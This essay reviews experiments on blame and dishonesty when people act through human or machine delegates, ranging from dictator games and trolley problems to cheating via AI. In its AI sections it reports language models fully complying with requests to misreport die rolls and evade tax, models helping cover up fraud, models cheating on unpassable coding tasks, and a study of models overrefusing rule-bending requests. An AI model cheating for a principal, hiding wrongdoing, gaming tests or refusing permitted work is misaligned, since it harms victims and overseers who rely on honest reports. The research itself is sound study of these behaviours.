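Delegation doesn't always make recipients worse off. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose in each round whether to delegate, and they kept the decision nearly half the time. Those who kept it gave less than the delegates did. People who delegated in more than half the rounds were also more generous than people who delegated less often. Selfish principals may have had little reason to trust a stranger with the decision when they could simply keep the money. If so, whether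 delegation hurts recipients depends partly on who delegates, and on whether delegates have to please their principals.

### Whom the victims punish

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let the victims respond. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, sharing 20 points worth about $2.40 each. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for himself and a second player but only 1 each for the two receivers. He could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. One receiver, picked at random, could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players, dividing the loss among them as he liked.

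Both receivers said in advance what they would do in every possible case. These are the average punishments in the main version, which had 144 participants:

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated and the delegate chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
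| The dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating was therefore profitable. Delegates chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so a dictator who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points, compared with 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 if he chose the unfair split himself and about 4.8 if he chose the fair one.

Many dictators seem to have anticipated this. When receivers could punish, 20 of 36 dictators delegated, compared with 6 of 35 in a version without punishment. In a ten-round version, the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not start punishing them more for delegating.

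However, letting dictators delegate did not make receivers worse off. When punishment was possible, 61% of groups ended up with the fair split if the dictator could delegate and 63% if he could not. The experiment is good evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment and that this works, but the finding that delegates share less comes from Hamman and colleagues.

The receivers were also not obviously wrong to go easy on dictators who delegated. The delegate could have chosen the fair split, and most delegates did, so the dictator had created a 40% risk of an unfair result instead of making it certain. Punishment proportional to that risk would have been 0.4 × 4.27, or about 1.7 points, which is not far above the actual 1.31.

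This explanation is less convincing given another version of the experiment, in which the dictator could pass the choice to a computerized die that everybody knew had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the dictator, more than twice as much as when a person had made the same choice. The risk was almost the same in both versions, since a separate group of students guessed that about 34% of human delegates would be unfair. So receivers were more lenient when there was another person to blame. Hart and Honoré might call this reasonable, because a free choice came between the dictator and the harm. Blomberg would say that a delegate's free choice should protect the dictator no better than a die. The punishments show that many people share the intuition behind Hart and Honoré's view, which philosophers on both sides already knew.

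The receivers' punishments also depended on luck. A dictator who delegated lost 1.31 points if the delegate was unfair and 0.24 if the delegate was fair, although the dictator had done the same thing in both cases. If these figures measure what dictators deserve, a dictator can deserve more punishment because of a choice he did not control.

Another problem with reading the points as amounts of blame is that no receiver could take more than seven in total. Receivers took about five points in total after an unfair split, whether or not the dictator had delegated. That fits the pie model, which Blomberg rejects, but the limit may partly explain it. When the dictator chose the unfair split himself, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from him. The limit would have stopped any of them from punishing a guilty delegate just as severely without letting the dictator off.

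The stakes were also low, since a dictator gained about $10 by choosing the unfair split. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, and the delegate could not refuse. A real owner chooses her manager, gives him instructions and may know how he treats people, all of which affect how much blame she deserves.

### Measuring responsibility by changes in probability

Bartling and Fischbacher tried to predict the punishments with a simple measure of responsibility, based on how much each player raised the probability of the unfair result compared with what an observer would have expected before anybody moved. Each player's responsibility is his share of the total increase. The measure assigns no responsibility if the result is fair, and it never assigns any to chance.

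In the main version, 14 of the 36 groups (about 39%) ended with the unfair split. Delegating raised the probability of an unfair split from 39% to 40%, because 40% of delegates chose it. A delegate who chose it then raised the probability from 40% to 100%. The dictator therefore caused about 1 point of the 61-point increase, which makes him roughly 2% responsible and the delegate 98%. Bartling and Fischbacher got the same figures when they used students' expectations of what other people would do.

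The responsibility measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, more than measures based on how unequal the result was (21%), how unkind each player's intentions were (29%), or both combined (37%). But it greatly underestimated how much receivers would punish dictators who delegated. These dictators bore a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two players (1.31 points out of 5.27), rather than the 2% the measure implied.

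The measure would give strange results if it were used to judge what people deserve. Suppose that seven in ten owners in a town threaten their tenants in person, and the rest leave them alone. One owner instead hires a manager who has a 50% chance of making threats, hoping that he will, and he does. The measure treats her as not responsible at all, because her neighbours behave so badly that her decision lowered the probability of threats from 70% to 50%. Bartling and Fischbacher did not intend the measure to capture everything that responsibility means, and it is more useful for predicting how people will react than for deciding whether their reactions are right.

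### Delegates who could not have been fair

A better test of whether the leniency is deserved would use a delegate who could not do the right thing. In *Shifting the Blame when Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, a thesis chapter, Oexl and Zachary Grossman describe such an experiment, with 236 participants at a Californian university. The dictator could split $20 equally among four people, or give $9 each to herself and a second player, leaving $2 for one receiver and nothing for the other. If she delegated, the second player could decide only which receiver got nothing, so delegating guaranteed an unfair result.

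Receivers punished the dictator less when she delegated, even though the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. They took $2.58 from a dictator who chose an unfair split directly and $1.92 from one who delegated. Delegation raised the delegate's punishment from $0.95 to $1.72. In a second version, the delegate only pressed a button that made the computer pick one of the two unfair splits. Delegation again reduced the dictator's punishment, from $2.17 to $1.64, but did not significantly increase the delegate's.

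The delegate in the first version does not seem to have deserved the extra punishment, since he had not volunteered for the job and somebody was going to get nothing whatever he did. The result also conflicts with Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which would assign him no responsibility because he did not make an unfair split more likely.

Delegating cut the dictator's punishment by 69% in Zurich, where the delegate could have been fair, but by only about 26% in California, where he could not. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but it suggests that much of the leniency in Zurich was a response to the delegate having a real choice, which many people would consider relevant to blame. The smaller reduction in California is harder to justify because the delegate there had no such choice.

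Dictators did not exploit this as much as they could have. About as many chose an unfair split themselves as delegated the choice, and those who expected delegation to reduce their punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl and Grossman suggest that getting someone else to do the harm may itself feel wrong.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) found a reduction in punishment of similar size with a different game. The first player had $10 to split with a recipient, but could instead sell an intermediary the right to split it. The intermediary had no say in the sale or the price. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings by any amount. First players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22 on average. Those who sold the right for $10 lost $4.30, though the recipient got nothing either way and the intermediary had nothing left to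 share.

Of the 64 participants, 36 punished direct action more harshly at least once, and 28 never did. In a variant called the Taking Game, involving a third player did not clearly reduce punishment. First players who ended up with $10 lost $4.08 without the third player's involvement and $3.67 with it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Coffman concludes that an intermediary reduces punishment by putting distance between the first player and the result.

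Acting through an intermediary can also reduce the credit people get for good deeds. In a separate study, Coffman compared buying a mosquito net for a pregnant woman in Kenya with giving a charity the money to buy one. Both descriptions referred to the same charity and the same nets, but people rewarded the indirect gift less. If an owner's good deeds also count for less when a manager carries them out, observers are doing more than excusing people who delegate, and may be paying most attention to whoever acted last.

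### Judging one case or comparing two

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price so steeply that some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports a series of experiments based on this case. Some participants read about a company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read about a company that sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant very unethical, the company that raised the price itself scored 6.85 and the company that sold the drug scored 5.05, even though the drug ended up more expensive in the second case.

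A third group compared the two cases side by side and judged the sale more unethical. The same reversal appeared when Paharia and colleagues replaced the drug with polluted building land or a coal-fired power station. But the indirect case always involved more harm, so people who compared the cases might still have thought acting indirectly was slightly better, while caring more about the larger harm.

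Two further experiments kept the price at $9 in every case. In the first, 518 people in Kentucky each judged one version:

| What the original company did | Rating from people who saw one version | Rating from people who saw all four |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug, and the buyer raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that the buyer would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
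| Paid another firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw only one version were more lenient towards indirect action even when the company knew about the price rise or had arranged it by contract. In the second experiment, 43 people saw all four versions and were lenient only when the company might not have known what the buyer would do. This fits Blomberg's view that foresight matters and the number of intermediaries does not, though a small difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 43.

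Paharia and colleagues argue that the leniency is a bias, partly because people often fail to ask why someone chose to act indirectly. When they suggested to some participants, before asking for a rating, that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, the company's score rose from 4.40 to 5.42. This does not prove that the more lenient judgments were mistaken. As they acknowledge, comparing cases can lead people to concentrate on whatever is easiest to compare. But people who condemn the owner for threatening a tenant herself, and excuse her for ordering the same threats, ought to be able to defend the difference when they see both cases together. Most participants who compared the cases apparently saw little reason to judge them differently.

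The effect may extend to what people are willing to do themselves. In another of these experiments, people said they were slightly more willing to hire a cleaning firm for $6.50 an hour than to hire a cleaner directly for $7, when the minimum wage was about $8. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People who saw both offers preferred to hire the cleaner directly. All of these choices were hypothetical.

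### How it feels to give an order

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's famous experiments, people obeyed orders to give what they thought were painful shocks. He found that people were even more likely to comply when another person delivered the shocks for them, and thought the distance from the victim made it easier to go along. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) used real shocks to study how such distance feels to the person giving the order and the person obeying it.

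Thirty-six young women took part in groups of three, and each took a turn as commander, as the person at the keyboard and as victim. In one condition, the woman at the keyboard decided whether to give the victim a painful shock, earning €0.05 each time she did, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and gave the order to the woman at the keyboard, and both earned €0.05 for each shock. Each condition had 60 trials.

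During the experiment, the women estimated the delay between each key press and a tone that followed it. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they move their finger voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves it. Psychologists therefore treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of having made something happen. After the experiment, the women also rated how responsible they had felt.

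| Role | Felt responsibility | Average estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely and pressed the key | 89% | 437 milliseconds |
| Pressed the key under orders | 41% | 487 milliseconds |
| Gave the orders | 81.5% | 477 milliseconds |
| Only watched | Not asked | 475 milliseconds |

Taking orders roughly halved the women's feeling of responsibility and lengthened their estimates, a fairly large effect (0.73 standard deviations). Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. Caspar and colleagues conclude that neither the commander nor the person obeying felt agency for the result.

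In their ratings, though, commanders said they felt about as responsible as people who chose and pressed the key themselves. The delay estimates concern a feeling that normally goes with moving one's own body, so it is not very surprising that people lack it when somebody else presses the key. An owner who orders threats may have no such feeling and still know that the threats are her doing. It matters more to the tenant whether she treats him worse as a result. In the experiment, the difference in treatment was small and only just statistically significant. On average, the women ordered 31.6 shocks out of 60 as commanders and gave 29.2 when they chose for themselves. They also knew that they would all change places, which may have restrained them.

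An earlier experiment, *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014), found something similar with harmless key presses. When a leader's action prompted a follower to act, the leader's estimates suggested a sense of agency over the follower's action but not over the tone it produced, possibly just because the tone came too late. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022) compared people who gave orders with people who only passed them on. Their feelings of responsibility differed, but their delay estimates did not. Nobody in that comparison carried out the action directly, so the comparison cannot show whether the sense of agency was weak in both groups or strong in both.

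People who follow orders do not always feel less responsible. In *“Just Following Orders” Doesn’t Let You Off the Hook Psychologically*, an interview with Nesterak, the researcher Maayan Malter describes five studies in which people felt more culpable when they carried out someone else's decision than when they made the decision themselves. Perhaps this is because people who obey wonder whether they should have refused, while people who decide for themselves can remember their reasons. If so, a manager who makes threats on the owner's orders may feel worse about them than the owner does.

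## Experiments in which people delegate to machines

An owner may be too ashamed to ask her manager to threaten a tenant, and a manager who dreads doing it may refuse. Both face what psychologists call a moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as having done wrong. Software feels no such discomfort, and delegating to it might also reduce the owner's. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas in 13 experiments.

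### The die-roll task

Most of these experiments used the die-roll task, a common measure of dishonesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports a number, and earns more for reporting a higher one. In these experiments, participants reported ten rolls and earned one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The extra 25 cents is a small temptation, but earlier research found that cheating on this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling. People also tend to be more honest when the rolls appear on a screen, as they did here, than when they roll in private.

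Study 1 randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. The first group reported the die rolls themselves, while the other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program. The second group wrote a rule for each face of the die, such as "when it shows 1, report 6". The third chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: one honest, one sometimes inflated, and one with only sixes. The fourth set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

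Study 2 repeated this with 801 people but let those in the last three groups report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and the table includes only those who did and the group that had no program. The last column shows how many people would have counted as honest if they had all chosen at random.

| How people reported the rolls | Participants in Study 1 | Participants in Study 2 | Honest in both studies | Honest if choosing at random |
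|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 205 | 95% | Almost none |
| By writing rules | 142 | 104 | About 75% | Almost none |
| By choosing example data | 150 | 103 | About 50% | 33% |
| By setting a dial | 153 | 99 | About 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when they could do so by choosing data or setting a dial, because a vague instruction is easier to disown. People were no more likely to delegate when offered these methods, but many cheated when they used them.

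About a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported in person, a result that also surprised the researchers. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because nobody can write "when it shows 1, report 6" and claim a misunderstanding. Lachs would probably point to the distance between the person and the act. It may also be easier to write a dishonest rule once than to look at a die and lie about it eight times.

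### One honest setting out of seven

The 15% figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of its seven positions, the "maximize accuracy" end, counted as honest. The "maximize profit" end counted as full cheating, and the five positions in between as partial cheating. People who set the dial at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, almost the same as the experiments found.

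Köbis and colleagues report two checks on their results, but neither removes this worry. They relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and got similar results, but the dial still had only one honest position. They also got the same main findings when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into three categories, but random settings would inflate those numbers too. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, describe a version of the dial whose seven positions produced totals of 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60. These average 47.6, so a group that set the dial at random would seem to have cheated a good deal.

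According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, between a third and a half of those who cheated on the dial chose the most dishonest setting. If they had set the dial at random, only one in six would have done so. Engelmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own experiment with 788 people. With the original labels, 31% chose the "maximize profit" end and 11% the "maximize accuracy" end.

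The same experiment tested whether people chose the middle because they didn't understand the dial. Half the participants could try each position and see what the program would report for ten sample rolls. They looked at 7.5 settings on average, and their predictions of what the program would do became more accurate. But 21% of them still chose the midpoint, compared with 19% of those who had no preview. Most of the people who chose it do not seem to have been confused. One participant explained that the aim was "to maximise the bonus without straying too far from accuracy".

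The dial leads people to ask for more dishonesty, and most of them know what they are asking for. But six of its positions allowed cheating and only one was honest, so a dial with three positions might have produced a higher figure than 15%. The large gap between the dial and reporting in person is more reliable than the exact size of the gap between the dial and the example data.

### Knowing about a lie and calling it one

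Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, attributes the dial result to deniability. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, she compares telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. Deniability could mean that the principal doesn't know what the delegate will do, or that she knows but hasn't had to say it.

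The evidence from Engelmann and colleagues favours the second explanation. Showing people the false reports in advance did not reduce cheating, but changing the labels on the dial did. When the ends read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share of people choosing the honest end rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the cheating end fell from 31% to 20%. The average bonus fell from 51 pence to 46 pence, compared with the 35 pence an honest participant would have earned.

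An owner who has read the false letters, and chooses the setting that sends them because it is labelled "fast vacancy", cannot avoid blame by pleading ignorance. She intends and foresees what will happen, which is all that Blomberg's principle about outcomes requires. It makes no difference that she would have balked at a setting labelled "deceive the tenant".

A more charitable reading is that some participants thought the experimenters were offering them a legitimate way to earn more. Engelmann and colleagues ask what could seem wrong with "maximizing profit" in a paid online experiment, and people did rate a high setting as more permissible under that label. If that reading is right, the participants' choices on the dial partly reflected how they understood the rules of the experiment. A landlord might similarly make the mistake of assuming that a company would not sell software with a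 setting that broke the law, which would be reasonable until she saw the letters.

Nils Köbis suggests in the same interview that regulators should consider limiting vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive areas such as finance and health care. He also wants systems to keep records of what people delegate. Rahwan points out that records would not always help, since "maximize my profit" could be an innocent goal or a veiled request to cheat. Limits on vague goals would make AI agents less convenient, because people use them largely to avoid spelling out every step. Honest labels would inconvenience users less, but few companies will want to label a setting "cheating".

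### What people ask for in plain language

People now mostly instruct machines in ordinary language, as they would a human delegate, so Köbis and colleagues could directly compare delegating to a machine with delegating to a person. In Study 3, each of the 390 principals reported ten die rolls personally, wrote an instruction for a human delegate and wrote another for a chatbot, in random order. They then said which numbers they had wanted each delegate to report.

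Principals said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40%. None of the measures showed that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. This counts against the idea that principals are ashamed to ask another person to cheat, although everybody was anonymous and nobody had to meet the delegate. An owner might be ashamed to ask this of a manager they have worked with for ten years.

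Plain language produced much less cheating than the dial. People could have written "get me as much as you can" and left the rest to the delegate, much as the owner did with "whatever it takes". Perhaps having to write a sentence made them think about what they wanted, whereas the dial let them choose a ready-made goal with a respectable name. However, the comparison is between different experiments, and the principals in Study 3 had watched videos of honest and dishonest reporting before they wrote anything.

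A principal who picks whichever program has the best results may never need to ask it to cheat. In a supplementary study, principals chose a delegate after seeing how several had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest delegates, human or machine, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Hamman and colleagues found similar pressure when delegates competed to share less money.

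### Which delegates complied

Köbis and colleagues recruited another 975 people to act as delegates. Each carried out four instructions, one of which would count for payment, and earned five cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. Only two of the ten rolls were sixes, so a delegate who refused to cheat for a principal who wanted ten sixes would give up 40 of a possible 50 cents.

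Human delegates fully complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating, while the AI model GPT-4 complied with 93%. Both nearly always followed instructions to be honest. The gap remained when humans received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for humans, so the way principals wrote to machines does not explain it.

About one instruction in seven asked for full cheating, or about 140 in every 1,000. Human delegates would carry out 59 of those 140, and machines would carry out 130. Switching from human delegates to machines would therefore more than double the amount of full cheating, even though the principals were no worse. Köbis and colleagues add that people will delegate more often once it is easy, which would increase the total further.

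They then gave the requests for full cheating to four models. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of them, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. (GPT-4's figure differs from the earlier one because the researchers used a different selection of instructions and ran each of them several times.)

The researchers also tested three messages meant to discourage cheating. One stated in general terms that dishonesty and harm are unfair, another stated that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." Each message went either in the system prompt, which holds the background instructions a company gives a model, or at the end of the principal's request. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually became honest whichever message it received. The other three models usually went on cheating unless the explicit prohibition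 came at the end of the request. Putting the prohibition there worked best overall and cut the odds of compliance with requests to cheat to less than a hundredth of what they had been.

Rahwan sees a paradox here, because somebody who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it. But a company could add one automatically, as the researchers did. A letting company, for example, could attach "never misstate a decision by the council" to every request its landlords make. A harder problem is that the company has to anticipate each kind of wrongdoing. Under that rule, the software might still falsely tell a tenant that the gas supply is unsafe.

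These results also complicate the explanation in terms of moral costs. Köbis and colleagues think machines comply more because they do not bear such costs, which plausibly explains why nothing held them back by default. But a single sentence could make the same models refuse most of the time, even though they still bore no moral costs. A delegate that feels nothing can still refuse reliably if its makers train or instruct it well enough.

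### Cheating on tax

When a participant inflates a die roll, only the researchers who pay for it lose money. Study 4 had a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the charity. Every dollar they hid therefore cost the Red Cross 35 cents, though most of them said they supported it.

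The 695 principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human delegates to declare 85.0%. This is the only direct sign in the main studies that people ask for more dishonesty from machines than from other people, and independent readers could not detect the difference in the instructions. The gap is small, but two percentage points would be a lot of money across a whole country's taxes.

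When a principal wanted to declare nothing, the delegates responded as follows:

| Delegate | Declared all the income | Declared some of it | Declared none of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When asked to cheat on tax, machines were again more than twice as likely as people to comply fully, but just as likely to declare everything. Machines almost always did one or the other, while the people who did not fully comply mostly compromised by hiding part of the money. Most people cheated at least a little when asked, though less thoroughly than the machines.

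That restraint could still matter to a victim. A manager told to frighten the tenant might send only one stern letter and tell the owner that he had done his best. Such half-hearted obedience protects people, but this protection is easy to miss because neither the principal nor the delegate has any reason to mention it.

### Models since 2024

The four models came out in 2023 and 2024, so their rates of compliance are weak evidence of how the models people use in late 2026 would behave. More recent tests suggest that compliance depends heavily on the model. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examined whether models working for a company would help hide fraud and violent crime to protect its profits. Some models resisted, but many went along with the cover-up.

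A model that refuses to cover up a violent crime might still add 25 cents to a bonus. The models in the earlier experiments complied less often with requests to evade tax than with requests to misreport die rolls, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar, named wrong. Even so, *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests based on financial crime, includes a response in which a model gave detailed instructions for tax evasion and money laundering when it should have refused. Models also differ widely in how often they cheat without being asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that, on coding tasks no honest program could pass, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103.

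More refusal is not always better. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines models that will not help people get around rules, even unjust or absurd ones. It excludes cases involving forgery, on the grounds that a model is right to refuse those however unjust the rule. By that standard, the software that forged a letter from the council should have refused, but software that would not help the tenant get around an absurd rule about visitors would be too restrictive.

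### Involving an AI in order to share the blame

People can make selfishness more comfortable by giving vague instructions or by involving something that seems able to take some of the responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman tested the second method in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, using a $10 dictator game. The dictators could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by telling the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants did this, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

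Participants who involved the AI gave significantly less. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. In a control version, the researchers replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program that followed the same procedure, to separate the effect of the AI's apparent agency from the effect of having a machine in the process.

Prosocial participants, who generally care more about how others fare, were the most likely to involve the AI. People might accept a delay to feel less guilty about keeping the money, but they have no reason to wait for a chatbot if they feel no guilt. The group that involved the AI gave less even though prosocial participants would normally have given more, so selfishness is a less likely explanation for the low transfers.

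The experiment does not prove that the AI caused the low transfers, because participants chose whether to involve it. Some may have decided to keep most of the money and then looked for a way to feel better about it. For the recipient, who would have received little anyway, this would be less worrying than an AI that made generous people mean.

Whatever caused participants to give less, ChatGPT was a poor candidate for sharing the blame, because it only passed on a payment code. It had even less say than the powerless delegates in Oexl and Grossman's Californian experiment. If participants felt less responsible because ChatGPT was there, they overestimated how much of the decision they had handed over.

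### Setting a machine's strategy in advance

Other experiments found that people behave better when they act through machines. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) had participants choose between their own interest, such as comfort in a car, and a collective one, such as the environment. Participants who programmed an autonomous vehicle beforehand cooperated more than those who decided as if they were driving. De Melo and colleagues concluded that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think more about wider goals.

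The same three researchers had found something similar in bargaining. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (2018), people who programmed a machine to represent them were fairer than people who bargained for themselves. But people were less fair to someone represented by a machine. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos and colleagues review research that supports the second finding. In one experiment, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person. If the tenant has his own AI agent answer the owner's letters, he may get worse treatment than if he writes back himself.

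Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied groups whose members had to contribute enough to a common fund or risk losing what they had kept. Groups did better when all their members let artificial delegates handle their contributions. The researchers suggest that such delegates work as commitment devices, which stop people from giving in to temptation or reacting to a betrayal.

Suppose six neighbours need to raise £1,200 for a flood barrier by each paying £20 a month for ten months. In the third month, one of them misses a payment. The others feel cheated, two of them stop paying, and the barrier never gets built, although all six would have been better off with it. If they had all set up payments at the start that nobody could cancel, nobody would have missed a payment and the others would have had nobody to punish. A machine that carries out a fixed plan can protect people from their own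 later decisions.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest. The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they gave people different tasks. Someone who programs a machine for a shared problem has to state what it will do in each situation, and can see what would happen if everybody did the same, while someone who turns a dial towards "profit" sets only a goal. Within the die-roll experiments, too, people were much more honest when they wrote out rules than when they set a goal.

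Openness cannot explain everything, however, because people who wrote rules for the die were still less honest than people who reported it themselves. The tasks also differ in their incentives, which probably matters as much. In the group experiments, cooperating can benefit a participant if others cooperate too, so a plan made in advance serves both the individual and the group. Inflating a die roll earns more money regardless of what others do, so a participant gains nothing by committing to honesty. There was also little room for improvement, because 95% of people were already honest when they reported the roll themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give people the same task and vary only whether they stated a rule or set a goal.

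If the owner of the flat had to write rules, the tenant would probably be better off. She might ask for "the flat empty by March" without hesitation, but few people would type "if he has not replied within a week, tell him the building is condemned". But rules made in advance can be too rigid. If she writes "no extensions after 1 March" in January, and the tenant's wife dies in February, the software will refuse him the extra fortnight she would have given if he had asked her in person.

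## Studies of how people judge means, effort and blame

Philosophers who defend means constraints often appeal to what most people would say about an imaginary case. Psychologists have asked large numbers of people about many of these cases, usually versions of the trolley problem. Most people approve of turning the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but far fewer approve of pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it.

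In the footbridge case, the rescuer both shoves the man and uses him as a means. If people mainly object to the shove, their answers give little support to the means principle.

### Pushing someone and using someone

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues tried to separate the two. They defined personal force as force that comes from a person's own muscles and acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole counts, but shooting them or dropping them through a trap door does not.

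In their first experiment, 468 people each judged one version of the footbridge case on a nine-point scale. The man's body stopped the trolley in every version, so he was always a means. People thought it less acceptable to push him with a pole than to open a trap door under him with a nearby switch. The gap was 0.40 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person judging the trap door would be more lenient than one judging the pole about 61% of the time. It made no significant difference whether the pusher used his hands or a pole, or whether the person using the switch stood next to the victim or far away.

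Another experiment, with 366 people, included two cases without personal force. In both, a man is standing on a side track that loops back towards the five. In one case only his body can stop the trolley, so he is a means. In the other, a heavy weight behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. People rated the two cases about the same. They were significantly harsher only when a rescuer deliberately pushed a man off a narrow bridge to get past him. They were much less harsh when the rescuer ran across knowing he would knock the man off.

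Greene and colleagues then reanalysed ratings of 19 other cases from an earlier study. On its scale, 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

Here, using someone as a means affected people's judgments even without personal force, but much less than with it. The loop cases may be a poor test, because it is hard to say whether someone who turns the trolley onto the loop intends the man's death.

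### How much being a means matters when nobody pushes

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) combined 101 studies, with 24,058 participants in total. When separate groups judged harm caused as a means and harm caused as a side effect, the average gap between their judgments was 0.99 standard deviations in studies that involved personal contact and 0.41 in studies that did not. The larger figure is hard to interpret because only the person harmed as a means was pushed or bumped in those studies, so it includes any objection to the contact itself.

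*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) went well beyond the American and European students used in most earlier studies, drawing on 70,000 responses from visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% of respondents would sacrifice the man on an ordinary side track, 72% the man on the loop, and 51% the man on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. However, the visitors had chosen to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men.

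Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded 81% of them from the main tests, mostly for already knowing about trolley problems or failing an attention check. To measure the effect of using someone as a means without personal force, they compared judgements of the ordinary side-track case with judgements of the trap-door case.

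| Comparison without personal force | Gap between side effect and means |
|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues, loop cases | No clear difference |
| Feltz and May, different people judging each case | 0.41 standard deviations |
| Feltz and May, the same people judging both | 0.24 standard deviations |
| Awad and colleagues, side track and loop | 9 percentage points |
| Bago and colleagues, after exclusions | 0.41 to 0.70 standard deviations, depending on the region |
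| Bago and colleagues, everyone included | 0.17 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on the region |

The effect is probably real, but small or moderate. The highest figures come from comparing a diverted trolley with a trap door, and Greene and colleagues suspect that people see dropping a man onto the tracks as a further harm. Personal force doesn't explain all of the difference in ratings, though. In the Western countries in Bago's study, replacing the side track with the trap door lowered ratings by 0.70 standard deviations, compared with only 0.29 for replacing the trap door with a pole.

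Nearly all of these studies are about people who do the harm themselves. An owner who orders threats uses the tenant's fear as a means, but she applies no force. If people react most strongly to a shove, they will tend to judge her leniently for a reason that has little to do with her intentions. This may help explain why participants in the drug-price experiments judged companies less harshly when they acted through someone else.

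### Whether these judgements support a means constraint

It is difficult to see why pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole should be morally worse than dropping him through a trap door. In both cases the rescuer uses the man, and he dies. Greene argues that the combination of using someone and pushing him sets off a mental alarm against typical acts of violence. On this view, people's reaction to the footbridge case is evidence about the alarm, and we should not base a moral principle on it.

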